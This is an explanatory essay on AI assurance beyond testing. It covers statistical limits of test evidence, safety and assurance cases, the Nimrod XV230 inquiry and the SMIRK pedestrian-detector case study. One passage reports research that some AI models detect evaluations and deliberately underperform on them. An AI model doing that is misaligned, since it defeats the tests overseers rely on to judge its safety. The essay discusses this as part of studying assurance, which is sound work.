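# Assurance of AI Systems Beyond Technical Testing

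## What assurance covers that testing does not

Assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence that a system has the properties its makers claim. The word comes from accountancy, and engineers used it for aircraft, nuclear plants and computer security long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. The people who need confidence in an AI system are mostly outsiders, such as a hospital buying software, a regulator deciding whether to allow it, or a patient. They usually cannot inspect the system, so they depend on what others show them.

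Test results are the most familiar evidence about an AI system. A developer runs the system on a set of cases and publishes the number of mistakes. Assurance includes that, but it also covers who at the company answers for the system, how the staff built and changed it, and whether all this evidence supports the conclusion that the system is safe to use in a given setting. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for organisations new to the subject, describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. The department expected no "silver bullet" and told organisations to combine several techniques.

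A hypothetical example helps distinguish the terms. A hospital wants to buy a triage tool for its emergency department. The tool reads each patient's vital signs and the nurse's notes, then sorts the patient into "see now" or "can wait". The most feared mistake is a missed emergency, where the tool sends a patient who needs immediate care to the waiting room.

### Testing, audit, certification and assurance

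*Conformity assessment* (2020), from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, gives the standard definitions of most of these terms. It defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. Running the triage tool on 3,000 old patient records and counting the missed emergencies is a test. In an audit, an auditor collects information and compares it with requirements set in advance. If the hospital's contract requires the vendor to repeat the tests before every update, an auditor could find from last year's release records that two updates went out untested.

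Conformity assessment is the general term for demonstrating whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. It can draw on tests, inspections and audits, and it can find that the requirements are not met. It can end in certification, where an independent body states that the requirements are met. When a vendor makes the same statement about its own product, ISO/IEC call it a declaration.

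All of this depends on the written requirements. A tool could meet a requirement to agree with experienced nurses nine times out of ten, hold a genuine certificate, and still send patients having heart attacks to the waiting room. Assurance starts with a claim about what the hospital needs to be true, and tests, audits and certificates matter insofar as they bear on that claim. The 2025 ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary for systems and software defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Usage elsewhere is looser than in the standards. Some authors write "audit" for what others call assurance, and reviewers at Carnegie Mellon University make their own distinction between the two.

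Who does the assessing also matters. In a first-party assessment, the vendor checks its own tool. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the tool, such as the hospital, and ISO/IEC also put regulators who protect consumers in this group. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the tool. An audit by a consultant is still first-party if the consultant acts on the vendor's behalf and under its control.

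Third-party assurance has obvious appeal but also some practical problems. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market but called the quality of their services unclear. The national accreditation service had not checked any of the bodies that issued certificates of competence in AI assurance. Assurance firms also complained that clients withheld information about their systems, sometimes for commercial reasons and sometimes because nobody had settled what an assessor needs to see. Embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a company with access to its systems, staff and documents, is one attempt to solve this problem.

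An assessor can look at two kinds of evidence. Outcome evidence concerns the system and its effects, such as test scores or the number of missed emergencies in the first six months of use. Process evidence concerns how people designed, built, approved and monitored the system. Outcome evidence is more direct, but there are reasons, mostly arithmetical, to examine process evidence too.

### Where testing runs out

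Suppose the vendor runs the tool on 3,000 past patients who needed immediate care, and the tool catches every one. Let p be the true chance of missing such a patient. If the cases are independent, the chance of catching all n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound is about 3/n, or one in a thousand for n = 3,000.

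A perfect score on 3,000 patients is compatible with a tool that misses one emergency in every thousand. A hospital that receives 5,000 such patients a year could therefore miss five of them. To lower the upper bound on the miss rate to one in a million, the vendor would need to test the tool on three million patients without a mistake.

Error-free test runs are also unlikely, even for good tools. If the true miss rate is one in 2,000, half of what the hospital will tolerate, the tool has about a 22% chance of handling 3,000 cases without a miss. A single miss raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on choosing test cases for AI systems, gives a formula for the number of cases needed in the usual situation, where some failures occur. For a tolerated rate of one in 1,000 and an expected rate of half that,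 the result is roughly 7,700 randomly chosen cases at 95% confidence.

Small samples make the point more brutally. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI evaluators, one safety check produced no false alarms in 20 trials, and the paper reports this as an upper limit of about 14%. That is the right way to report a zero. The published zeros of large AI developers can be much harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared zero and near-zero results from several of them and found that the counts referred to different things. OpenAI's covered repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's covered separate tasks with 30 attempts at each. Google's Gemini report treated a challenge as solved if any one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A bare "0%" with no count attached gives no bound at all.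 (The comparison took one document per developer, so it cannot show how common the habit is.)

Tests still have value, and Kaur (2026) defends them in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* against people who consider them worthless. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. If a harm turns up once in a hundred prompts, 299 clean prompts are enough to keep the risk of passing a bad model below 5%, which is the 3/n rule again. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is more than large enough for this. If the harm turns up once in a thousand prompts, the same 520 prompts provide very little information. A clean result from a model with that harm rate is 0.77 times as likely as one from a model with half that rate, where a ratio of 1 would mean no information. If testing is limited to 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot even halve the odds that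 the model is the worse of the two when the worse model's harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

Kaur does offer a way to get more evidence from a testing budget, which is to use tests that better distinguish unsafe models from safe ones. For example, a red-team campaign might break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, though these rates are illustrative and nobody has measured them for a real campaign. If such a campaign failed to break a model, that one result would be as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 prompts without a harmful response, drawn from a fixed list aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm.

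The 3/n bound depends on assumptions that are hard to meet for AI systems. One is that the test cases are a random sample of the situations the system will meet in service. Another is that failures are identified correctly. The triage vendor's 3,000 records may come from a city teaching hospital where staff complete the notes after their shift, whereas notes written at three in the morning in a small hospital might be half a sentence long. The records' "right answers" are also unreliable, because a patient whom staff wrongly sent home may never appear as an emergency.

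For the test results to remain valid, the system also has to stay the same. If the vendor retrains the model in March, the 3,000 clean cases from January come from a version the ward no longer uses. Changes around the tool, such as a new intake form or a different mix of patients, have much the same effect.

The last assumption is that the system behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. A blood pressure monitor cannot detect a test, but some AI models can, and Kaur cites work showing that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. If a model follows a single policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, further prompts only provide more information about that policy, not about how the model behaves on the ward. This is a remote concern for a simple classifier trained on vital signs, but a real one for a triage tool built on a general-purpose language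 model.

### Knowing how a system works and how it fails

Aviation found decades ago that testing alone could not show that an airliner's critical systems were reliable enough. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who both come from the engineering of safety-critical computer systems, explains why. Regulators want catastrophic failures in an airliner to be so rare that none is expected in the whole life of a fleet, which works out at about one per billion flying hours. But without other information, a system that has run for n hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another n. Testing up to the required level would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

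Airliners do reach that level, as their safety record shows. The confidence must therefore come from something other than tests, and Bloomfield and Rushby point to that phrase about the absence of other information. Engineers have such information because they examine the design and construction until they have good reason to think that few or no faults remain. A feasible amount of testing then supports that conclusion. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) turns this principle into a requirement that engineers understand how the system works and how it can fail, and be able to explain what gives it the properties on which safety depends.

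A neural network does not meet that demand. Training sets millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can yet tell from them why the network will behave well in all circumstances. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat the network as an untrusted component and base the assurance on what surrounds it. For the triage tool, that might be a rule in ordinary software that sends any patient with dangerously low blood oxygen to "see now", whatever the model outputs. The rule is only a few lines long, so an engineer can check it completely, and it protects those patients even if the model performs very badly.

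A guard of this kind catches only what it can detect. A patient in the early stages of a serious infection may have fairly normal readings, with the warning sign in the nurse's notes, and reading the notes takes AI. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the same difficulty in self-driving cars. In the fatal Uber collision in Arizona in 2018, the car's sensors picked up the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never worked out her path. An emergency brake that relied on the same perception software would have been subject to the same errors.

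Bloomfield and Rushby's other main point is about how much of the system to assess. They want assurance to aim at "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI", which is an attempt to make the model itself trustworthy. Many bad failures happen when every component meets its specification but the parts and the people interact badly. They cite an analysis of a machine-learning system for monitoring prescription drugs, in which Jatho and colleagues found previously unrecognised hazards in the social setting. In the triage case, nurses might stop rechecking the "can wait" patients once the tool has been right for a month. Patients would then come to harm even though the model performed exactly as tested, and no benchmark of the model would have caught the problem.

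Bloomfield and Rushby call aligning opaque models an intractable problem and would like the field to stop trying. That seems stronger than their argument supports. They concede that where AI performs most of a system's functions, the external check will probably need AI as well. Someone would then have to trust a model after all, so evidence about models still matters. In their longer, milder report, they describe a spectrum from trusting the AI component fully to not trusting it at all, and they see merit in both approaches when done well. Their narrower claim, that a safe model does not guarantee a safe deployment, is much harder to dispute.

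### Governance, process and argument

If tests cannot carry the claim alone, the rest of the support has to come from governance, from process and from explicit argument.

Governance covers who makes decisions and who is accountable for them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists a baseline that includes clear lines of responsibility, a named person in charge of data management, and routes for staff at any level to raise concerns. For the triage tool, good evidence of governance would be a dated record showing that a night nurse reported a wrongly sorted patient, which manager received the report, and that the manager decided to suspend the tool. An organisation chart would be weaker evidence because it shows only that a reporting route formally exists, not that it works in practice.

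Process evidence for the same tool could be the vendor's release log, which records the tests each version passed and the version now running on the ward. The hospital can use it to tell whether January's test results still apply in April.

The argument is the written reasoning that connects evidence to claim. Engineers set it out in an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim at the top is that the system is acceptably safe. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) defines an assurance case as an auditable artefact that argues convincingly and soundly for a claim, from tangible evidence and in a given context. Powell and Oswald (2024), writing about AI in UK national security, make it the central document in deciding whether a system is suitable to deploy. Its parts are the claim (what someone asserts), the evidence (the facts underneath) and the argument (why those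 facts support that assertion). Many cases also record defeaters, which are specific reasons why some part of the reasoning might be wrong. A recorded defeater with a proper answer is about the best evidence there is that somebody has examined the argument. For the triage tool, a very small case might read:

- Claim: in this emergency department, the tool sends fewer than one in 1,000 of the patients who need immediate care to the waiting room.
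- Argument: a clean run on n independent cases, drawn at random from the department's own patients, puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/n, provided that the version on the ward is the version tested.
- Evidence: the tool missed none of 3,000 such patients from the past two years, and the release log shows the same version in service.
- Defeater: the 3,000 records contain no children, and the department began admitting children in March.

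With the last line, the claim no longer holds as written. The hospital can restrict the tool to adults or collect new evidence on children, but it can no longer rely on the 3,000 alone. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard lists several places where such doubt can arise, including the step from supporting claims to conclusion, the scope of the context, and the relevance and trustworthiness of the evidence. It also calls for the case to be updated as the system and its use change, which is how someone should notice the gap in evidence on children. The standard sets the structure of a case but not the quality of its contents, so a case can be complete in form and still wrong, as the British military learned with its Nimrod aircraft.

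An integrated approach combines test results, governance, process and argument into a single judgement, so that each piece can support an assumption on which another depends. The test score still applies in April because the release log ties it to the version in use. Incident reports from the ward show whether the test cases resembled real patients, and the named manager is responsible for acting on open defeaters. If these pieces are reviewed separately, each can look fine while the whole fails. A hospital with an exemplary committee could pass a governance audit while using a bad tool, and a good tool could pass its tests but then be used on the wrong patients.

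Bloomfield and Rushby quantify the gain from combining design evidence with test results. If examining the design leaves experts 95% confident that a system contains no faults, then after n hours without failure they can expect another 10n without failure, whereas tests alone would give only even odds of another n. Regulators can apply this in stages. Ten thousand hours of testing without failure would support the 100,000 hours that a small first fleet might run in a year, and a year without failure would support the next. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has objected that such a scheme exposes the earliest users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but argue that the initial risk is already tolerable.

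Nearly all of the confidence in this calculation comes from the 95% figure, though. A system with a 95% chance of containing no faults has at least a 95% chance of never failing because of one, before anybody runs a test. The figure may be fair for conventional software that engineers have examined line by line. It is hard to see how anyone could justify it for a neural network, since users can usually find some mistakes within an afternoon. In the triage tool, a figure that high might be justified for the blood-oxygen rule, but it would not be for the model behind it.

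## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that failed

British industry adopted safety cases in response to accidents. *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) begins the history with the Windscale nuclear accident of the 1950s. Kelly notes that the industries involved already had safety standards, but these were often prescriptive codes. A company can follow such a code to the letter without working out what might go wrong on its own site.

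Offshore safety law changed after the explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where 167 people died on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The first was to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). According to a ministerial statement in the records of the UK Parliament (1990), government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults, some of which led to successful prosecutions of its operator. Inspection had not been enough, so Cullen wanted the operator to set out its own case for the platform's safety and the regulator to keep reviewing it.

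Offshore regulations followed in 1992, and in September 2002 the Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. The requirement applied to the Nimrod, which had circled over Piper Alpha on the day of the disaster, helping to coordinate the rescue.

### Four years of work

The Nimrod MR2 was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft descended from the Comet airliner. The first one to enter RAF service, in October 1969, had the serial number XV230. The Nimrod's safety case was therefore an attempt, three decades late, to find anything in the design that could cause a catastrophe. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the official review, as quoted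 in the *London Review of Books* article *Normalisation of Deviance*.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, traces the danger to three decisions. In about 1969 the manufacturer ran a duct for very hot air through the lower fuselage. About ten years later it added an air-conditioning pack that drew on this duct, so the duct stayed hot in flight. In about 1989 it fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. Fuel could now overflow from a tank valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep through the joints into the compartment that held the duct.

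BAE's engineers listed a fire hazard at this duct, as Hazard H73, but never assessed it properly. Their reports left it "Open" and "Unclassified". Of all the hazards, 40% were open and 30% unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that the job was complete, and Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not tell them how much was still open. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he said that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

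The ministry's own manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, now uses the Nimrod as its cautionary example and goes through the errors one by one. The main ones concern the compartment with the duct:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment. | The compartment had neither. |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started. | Crews used it throughout the flight. |
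| Insulation kept the outside of the duct cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition. |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006. |

If the leak figure was a rate per aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or some 3,400 Nimrods in the air day and night. Anyone who serviced the aircraft could have pointed this out. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, helped write the case, and very few people there knew it existed. The full version could be read at only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. In November 2004, while work on the case was under way, the air-conditioning duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

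### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, XV230 was flying over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing refuelling from a tanker, the crew received a fire warning and a smoke warning almost together. Within two minutes, a camera operator saw flames behind the starboard engines. The pilots turned for Kandahar, but the fire was in a part of the fuselage that nobody could reach and that had no automatic extinguishers. Six minutes after the first fire warning, the pilot of a nearby Harrier saw the aircraft explode. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave gave this timeline in another speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013).

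Most of the wreckage later disappeared. BAE responded that nobody would ever finally determine the cause, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Haddon-Cave, however, had no doubt that the hot duct ignited the fuel. He thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, and that a leaking coupling was the next most likely source.

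If he was right about the overflow, nothing on the aircraft broke. The valve released fuel as designed, and the duct was meant to be hot. Either part would have passed a test on its own. To find the danger, someone had to consider what else was in the compartment, which is the kind of thinking a safety case is meant to prompt.

### What the review found

The review concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave attributed the incompetence to everyone involved assuming that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they just wrote down what they already knew.

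Thirty years of flying was evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seemed. The fleet had already lost at least three aircraft to other causes, including a bird strike and a stall. The refuelling equipment had been in place for only about half of the period, and the RAF had been flying the aircraft much harder since the late 1990s. Much of the record therefore came from aircraft whose equipment or use differed in ways that mattered for this hazard.

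Haddon-Cave blamed all three organisations. BAE planned its work badly, rushed it and misled its customer. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's project team put a fairly junior person in charge with little supervision, did not read the reports carefully, and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. Haddon-Cave said the team had "outsourced its thinking". Because three organisations had put their names to the case, an outsider could naturally have assumed that it had been checked three times.

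The pressure came partly from a target, set after a 1998 defence review, for the ministry's logistics organisation to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. Chapter 13 of the Nimrod Review describes how managers gave safety less priority as they concentrated on reorganisation and savings.

It is harder to say how much the safety case was to blame. According to MIT's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, the review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. That slightly overstates their role, since the design flaws existed long before the case. But a false statement that the compartment had fire suppression gave readers a good reason to stop worrying about fire, and Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" in this way. They were long and obscure, written by consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, and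 auditors checked the process behind them more than the substance. Several years earlier, witnesses had made much the same complaints to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them. He recommended that the services write their own, keep them short and give front-line crews a major role. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" to remind people that the point is to manage risk, not to assume safety. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to his statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009).

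### Leveson's objection

A new name does little to address the most serious criticism of safety cases, which comes from Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety at MIT. A safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe, and the people writing it then look for support. They usually find some, and they tend to overlook or explain away whatever does not fit. This is confirmation bias, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists it among the problems on which Leveson and Haddon-Cave largely agree. The format makes the problem worse because a hazard that nobody thought of leaves no visible gap in the safety case.

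The objection also applies to whoever approves the case. Leveson (2016) notes in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that regulators can base decisions on very different kinds of evidence. In *The Next Accident Awaits* (Rae and Ladkin, 2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae relayed her suggestion that safety cases lead regulators to think like the people presenting the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin asked why, if so, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from the same bias. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that submitted the same arguments about the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias in the safety-case assessors. That is one engineer's experience, and bias is hard to see from inside a profession. Hobbs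 (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of confirmation bias.

The Nimrod case does not fit either side's argument well. The belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" is a clear example of confirmation bias, but people held it before they started writing the safety case, and they would probably have brought it to a hazard checklist too. QinetiQ's failure was also more basic than a biased reading of the evidence, because its staff had not read the evidence.

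### Independent challenge and Assurance 2.0

One reply to Leveson is to have someone else challenge the safety case. *MASSC Issue 3* calls for independent assurance from people free of undue commercial, peer or rank pressure. But the Nimrod had an independent adviser, so independence alone gives little protection. Kelly observes that challenging a safety case takes different skills from writing one, and that projects often lack them. A useful challenger for the Nimrod would have read the reports and then gone to Kinloss to look inside the compartment.

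The other reply is to build the attack into the method. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020) Bloomfield and Rushby, whose case for looking beyond test results appeared earlier, keep the usual structure of claims, arguments and evidence but require authors to search for defeaters as they write. The method works roughly as follows, with the Nimrod as a hypothetical example:

1. The authors set out the case. Besides claims, evidence and arguments, they write down side claims, which *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes as extra justification or assumptions that an argument needs. If the claim is that fuel cannot catch fire near the duct, one side claim would be that the drawings match the aircraft as it flies today.
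2. They check the logic. If the supporting claims and side claims are all true, the claim above them has to be true as well. Where it could still be false, something is missing and the authors have to add it. They also have to show that the evidence is strong enough for the claims that rest directly on it.
3. They try to prove themselves wrong. For an important claim they can write a countercase, which argues for the opposite as well as possible. An engineer with the task of showing that fuel does reach the hot duct would soon be asking the ground crew about spills during refuelling. The authors record every defeater and how they answered it.
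4. They judge the doubts that remain. Some defeaters have no complete answer, and the authors must either accept the risk openly, with reasons, or withdraw the claim.

The Nimrod case could not have passed under these rules. H73 was in effect an unanswered defeater, and the claim that the aircraft was safe did not follow while it stayed open. The countercase also answers Leveson fairly directly, because it gives somebody a reason to want bad news. However, a team convinced that its aircraft is safe can still write weak defeaters and rebut them. The Nimrod reports did mark H73 as open, but they had no reader with both the authority and the inclination to refuse a signature, and no notation can supply one.

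A good argument also cannot make up for bad work earlier in the project. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe the assurance case as the last of eight steps in safety engineering, after others such as describing the environment and analysing the hazards. They report that failures in modern aircraft came from requirements that did not cover the hazards, and that no crash happened because engineers failed to check the system against its safety requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not deal with the failure of a single sensor. The Nimrod is an older design, but it fits the pattern.

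### Whether assurance cases work

There is little evidence on whether safety cases improve safety. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) reviewed the field under a NASA contract, presenting twelve examples of assurance cases from different industries and surveying how people evaluate them. Their 2017 report examined what it means for assurance cases to "work". Examples can show that organisations use the method and how they do so, but not how many accidents the same organisations would have had without it.

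Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who are sympathetic to safety cases, describe many claims about their benefits but little empirical support. They reject some of the criticism, such as the idea that engineers only ever write the case at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. They also point out that the same questions apply to every other safety activity. Research on practitioners does not provide the missing support. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) found that little was known even about what safety experts thought of the method, and their opinions would not be accident data.

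Better evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents would be hard to get. Major accidents are rare, so a comparison would need many years of data. Industries usually adopted safety cases after a disaster, when they were also making many other changes, so the effect of the cases is hard to isolate. The Nimrod shows that a safety case can fail completely, but there would be no inquiry into a fire that a safety case had prevented. On present evidence, it is reasonable to think that writing a good case helps people find problems, but not to treat the existence of a case as evidence of safety.

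### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers have tried to measure the strength of a case by giving each claim a probability and calculating the confidence in the conclusion. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such proposals, by Rushby's (2017) count, in a report for NASA. They found little evidence that the results were trustworthy and showed that the methods could give implausible answers.

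*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby do not expect this verdict to apply to Assurance 2.0, because they calculate probabilities conservatively and only for cases that have already passed the logical checks. Checking the logic first removes one source of nonsense, but the inputs are still expert judgements. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values for higher-level claims mean little and that the numbers are useful mainly for comparison.

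Suppose a conclusion needs three claims to be true, an expert is 90% confident in each, and the claims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. The confidence that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves more than a one in four chance that at least one is false. Confidence falls further as claims are added. With twenty independent claims, even 99% confidence in each gives only about 82% confidence in all of them.

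The answer changes if the claims are dependent. If the three claims are either all true or all false, perhaps because they rely on the same set of drawings, the joint confidence is 90%. If no two of them can be false at once, the three 10% doubts add up, and the joint confidence is 70%. An assessor who doesn't know how the claims are related can only say that the figure is between 70% and 90%.

A shared weakness raises the figure here because every claim has to be true. It has the opposite effect on layers of protection, where one sound layer is enough. The Nimrod case gave three reasons not to worry about a fire: fuel rarely leaked, the duct was seldom hot, and a suppression system would put out any flames. Suppose each had a 10% chance of being false. If they were independent, all three would be false one time in 1,000. If they shared a single weakness, all three could be false as often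 as one time in ten. All three were false, and they did share a weakness, because the people who wrote the case had not checked it with anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft.

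## A safety case for a pedestrian detector

SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that stops a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian, and it exists only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its safety case, published after a two-year project between Swedish research institutes and engineering firms. Researchers had many proposals for arguing that machine learning is safe, but hardly any complete examples to examine. Unlike the Nimrod's safety case, SMIRK's is public, and anyone can download it with the software and the 185 gigabytes of images behind it.

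The team followed AMLAS, a University of York method set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which provides a process and ready-made argument outlines. The six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage ends in an argument, and together these arguments form the safety case for the component. For SMIRK, the process produced 34 documents, data sets and other items. Borg and colleagues believed they were the first outside York to apply the whole method, though its developers gave them a workshop.

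In SMIRK, a radar tracks objects ahead, and if the car would reach one within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, a "safety cage" uses mainly a second network to check whether the object resembles the training data. This check is meant to stop the car from braking for something like a traffic cone. If the object passes the check, the car brakes at full power. The team deliberately chose easy operating conditions: an empty single-lane country road, clear weather with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian, who is always upright.

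### From a hazard to a threshold

Scoping sets out what the component has to do for the car to be safe. The claim is that the component meets its allocated safety requirements in the stated conditions. The evidence is a system description and a workshop where the partners identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for nothing, which the team calls ghost braking. That could be fatal too, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

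A sceptic could question this stage's assumptions. AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements it receives are correct, so a hazard that the workshop overlooked would probably go unnoticed. The safety case also starts only after the radar has detected a pedestrian. If the radar misses a child, the neural network never receives an image. The simulator gave every pedestrian, child or adult, the same radar signature.

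The second stage translates the system's requirements into ones that engineers can test on a model. For missed pedestrians, the chain looks like this:

1. Hazard: SMIRK misses a pedestrian and the car does not brake.
2. System requirement: SMIRK brakes if, and only if, the car is about to hit a pedestrian.
3. Component requirement: when the radar reports a pedestrian less than four seconds away, the component identifies that pedestrian.
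4. Threshold: within 50 metres, the component misses pedestrians in no more than 7% of images.
5. Measurement: it misses them in 3.2% of the images in the final tests.

The claim at this stage is that the lower requirements capture the intent of the higher ones. To support this claim, reviewers from the partner organisations each inspected the requirements document from an assigned perspective and later checked that its authors had fixed the problems.

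The weak step is from 3 to 4, because the team adapted the 7% limit from earlier research rather than deriving it from the hazard. A related target, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that SMIRK could reach 93% and that the system then performed well in the simulator. These checks are useful, but they do not show how many missed pedestrians would be acceptable.

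*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a better way to set a threshold, using a hypothetical stop-sign detector. Engineers first decide how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide that figure by the number of signs along those miles to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign many times, so the engineers also work out how many of those images the detector must get right for the car to stop in time. In the example, the detector must get 95% of images right within 80 metres, though the paper does not show the arithmetic.

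That arithmetic, and therefore the safety of the threshold, depends heavily on whether the misses are independent. Suppose a car needs to recognise a pedestrian in at least one of five images, and the detector misses 7% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all five is 0.07⁵, or about two in a million. If the images are so alike that the detector fails on all or none of them, the chance is 7%.

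### Data and training

The claim in the third stage is that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough to train and test the model. The SMIRK team wrote scripts that generated 4,928 scenes, in which one of eight human figures crosses the road or moves along it at various speeds, angles and distances. Another 100 scenes contain simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The labels are accurate almost by construction, because the simulator itself places each figure. The team also ran automatic checks on the images and compared the mix of pedestrians with Swedish accident statistics.

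Completeness is the easiest of these properties to criticise. All the children in the data are boys, all the road workers are men, and the only non-human objects are five geometric shapes, including pyramids. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that a scene contains only what a script adds, and that there is barely any variation apart from moving clouds. Even if SMIRK is good at ignoring the shapes, the data cannot show whether it would ignore a deer or a wheelie bin.

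For model learning, the claim is that the team developed the model sensibly and that it meets the requirements on the team's own test images. The team trained YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on three of the eight figures and logged its choices. It set the confidence threshold to give false detections in 0.1% of the images used for tuning. On the test images, which contained new figures and shapes, the false detection rate within 80 metres was 0.42%, four times the limit. The safety cage then cut this rate to 0.012%, while causing the system to miss only 20 more pedestrians in over 100,000 images.

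The jump from 0.1% to 0.42% suggests that the threshold, tuned on three figures and a cylinder, did not generalise well. The cage compensated for this, and at that point it seemed to have almost no drawbacks.

### What the independent tests found

Verification repeats the tests on images not used in development, to support the claim that the model still meets its requirements. Engineers from a different company in the same project ran these tests on 208,884 images, which featured three new figures (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker) and two new shapes.

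| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row shows that, with the cage, it fails one. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences. The team tested against a limit of 3%, which SMIRK met.

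The same row shows that the misses come in clusters. With the cage, the component missed about 2% of the pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.4% of the sequences would contain two or more of them, but the actual figure was six times that. Multiplying miss rates as if the misses were independent would therefore understate the chance of repeated misses, so it can't justify a reassuring figure such as two in a million.

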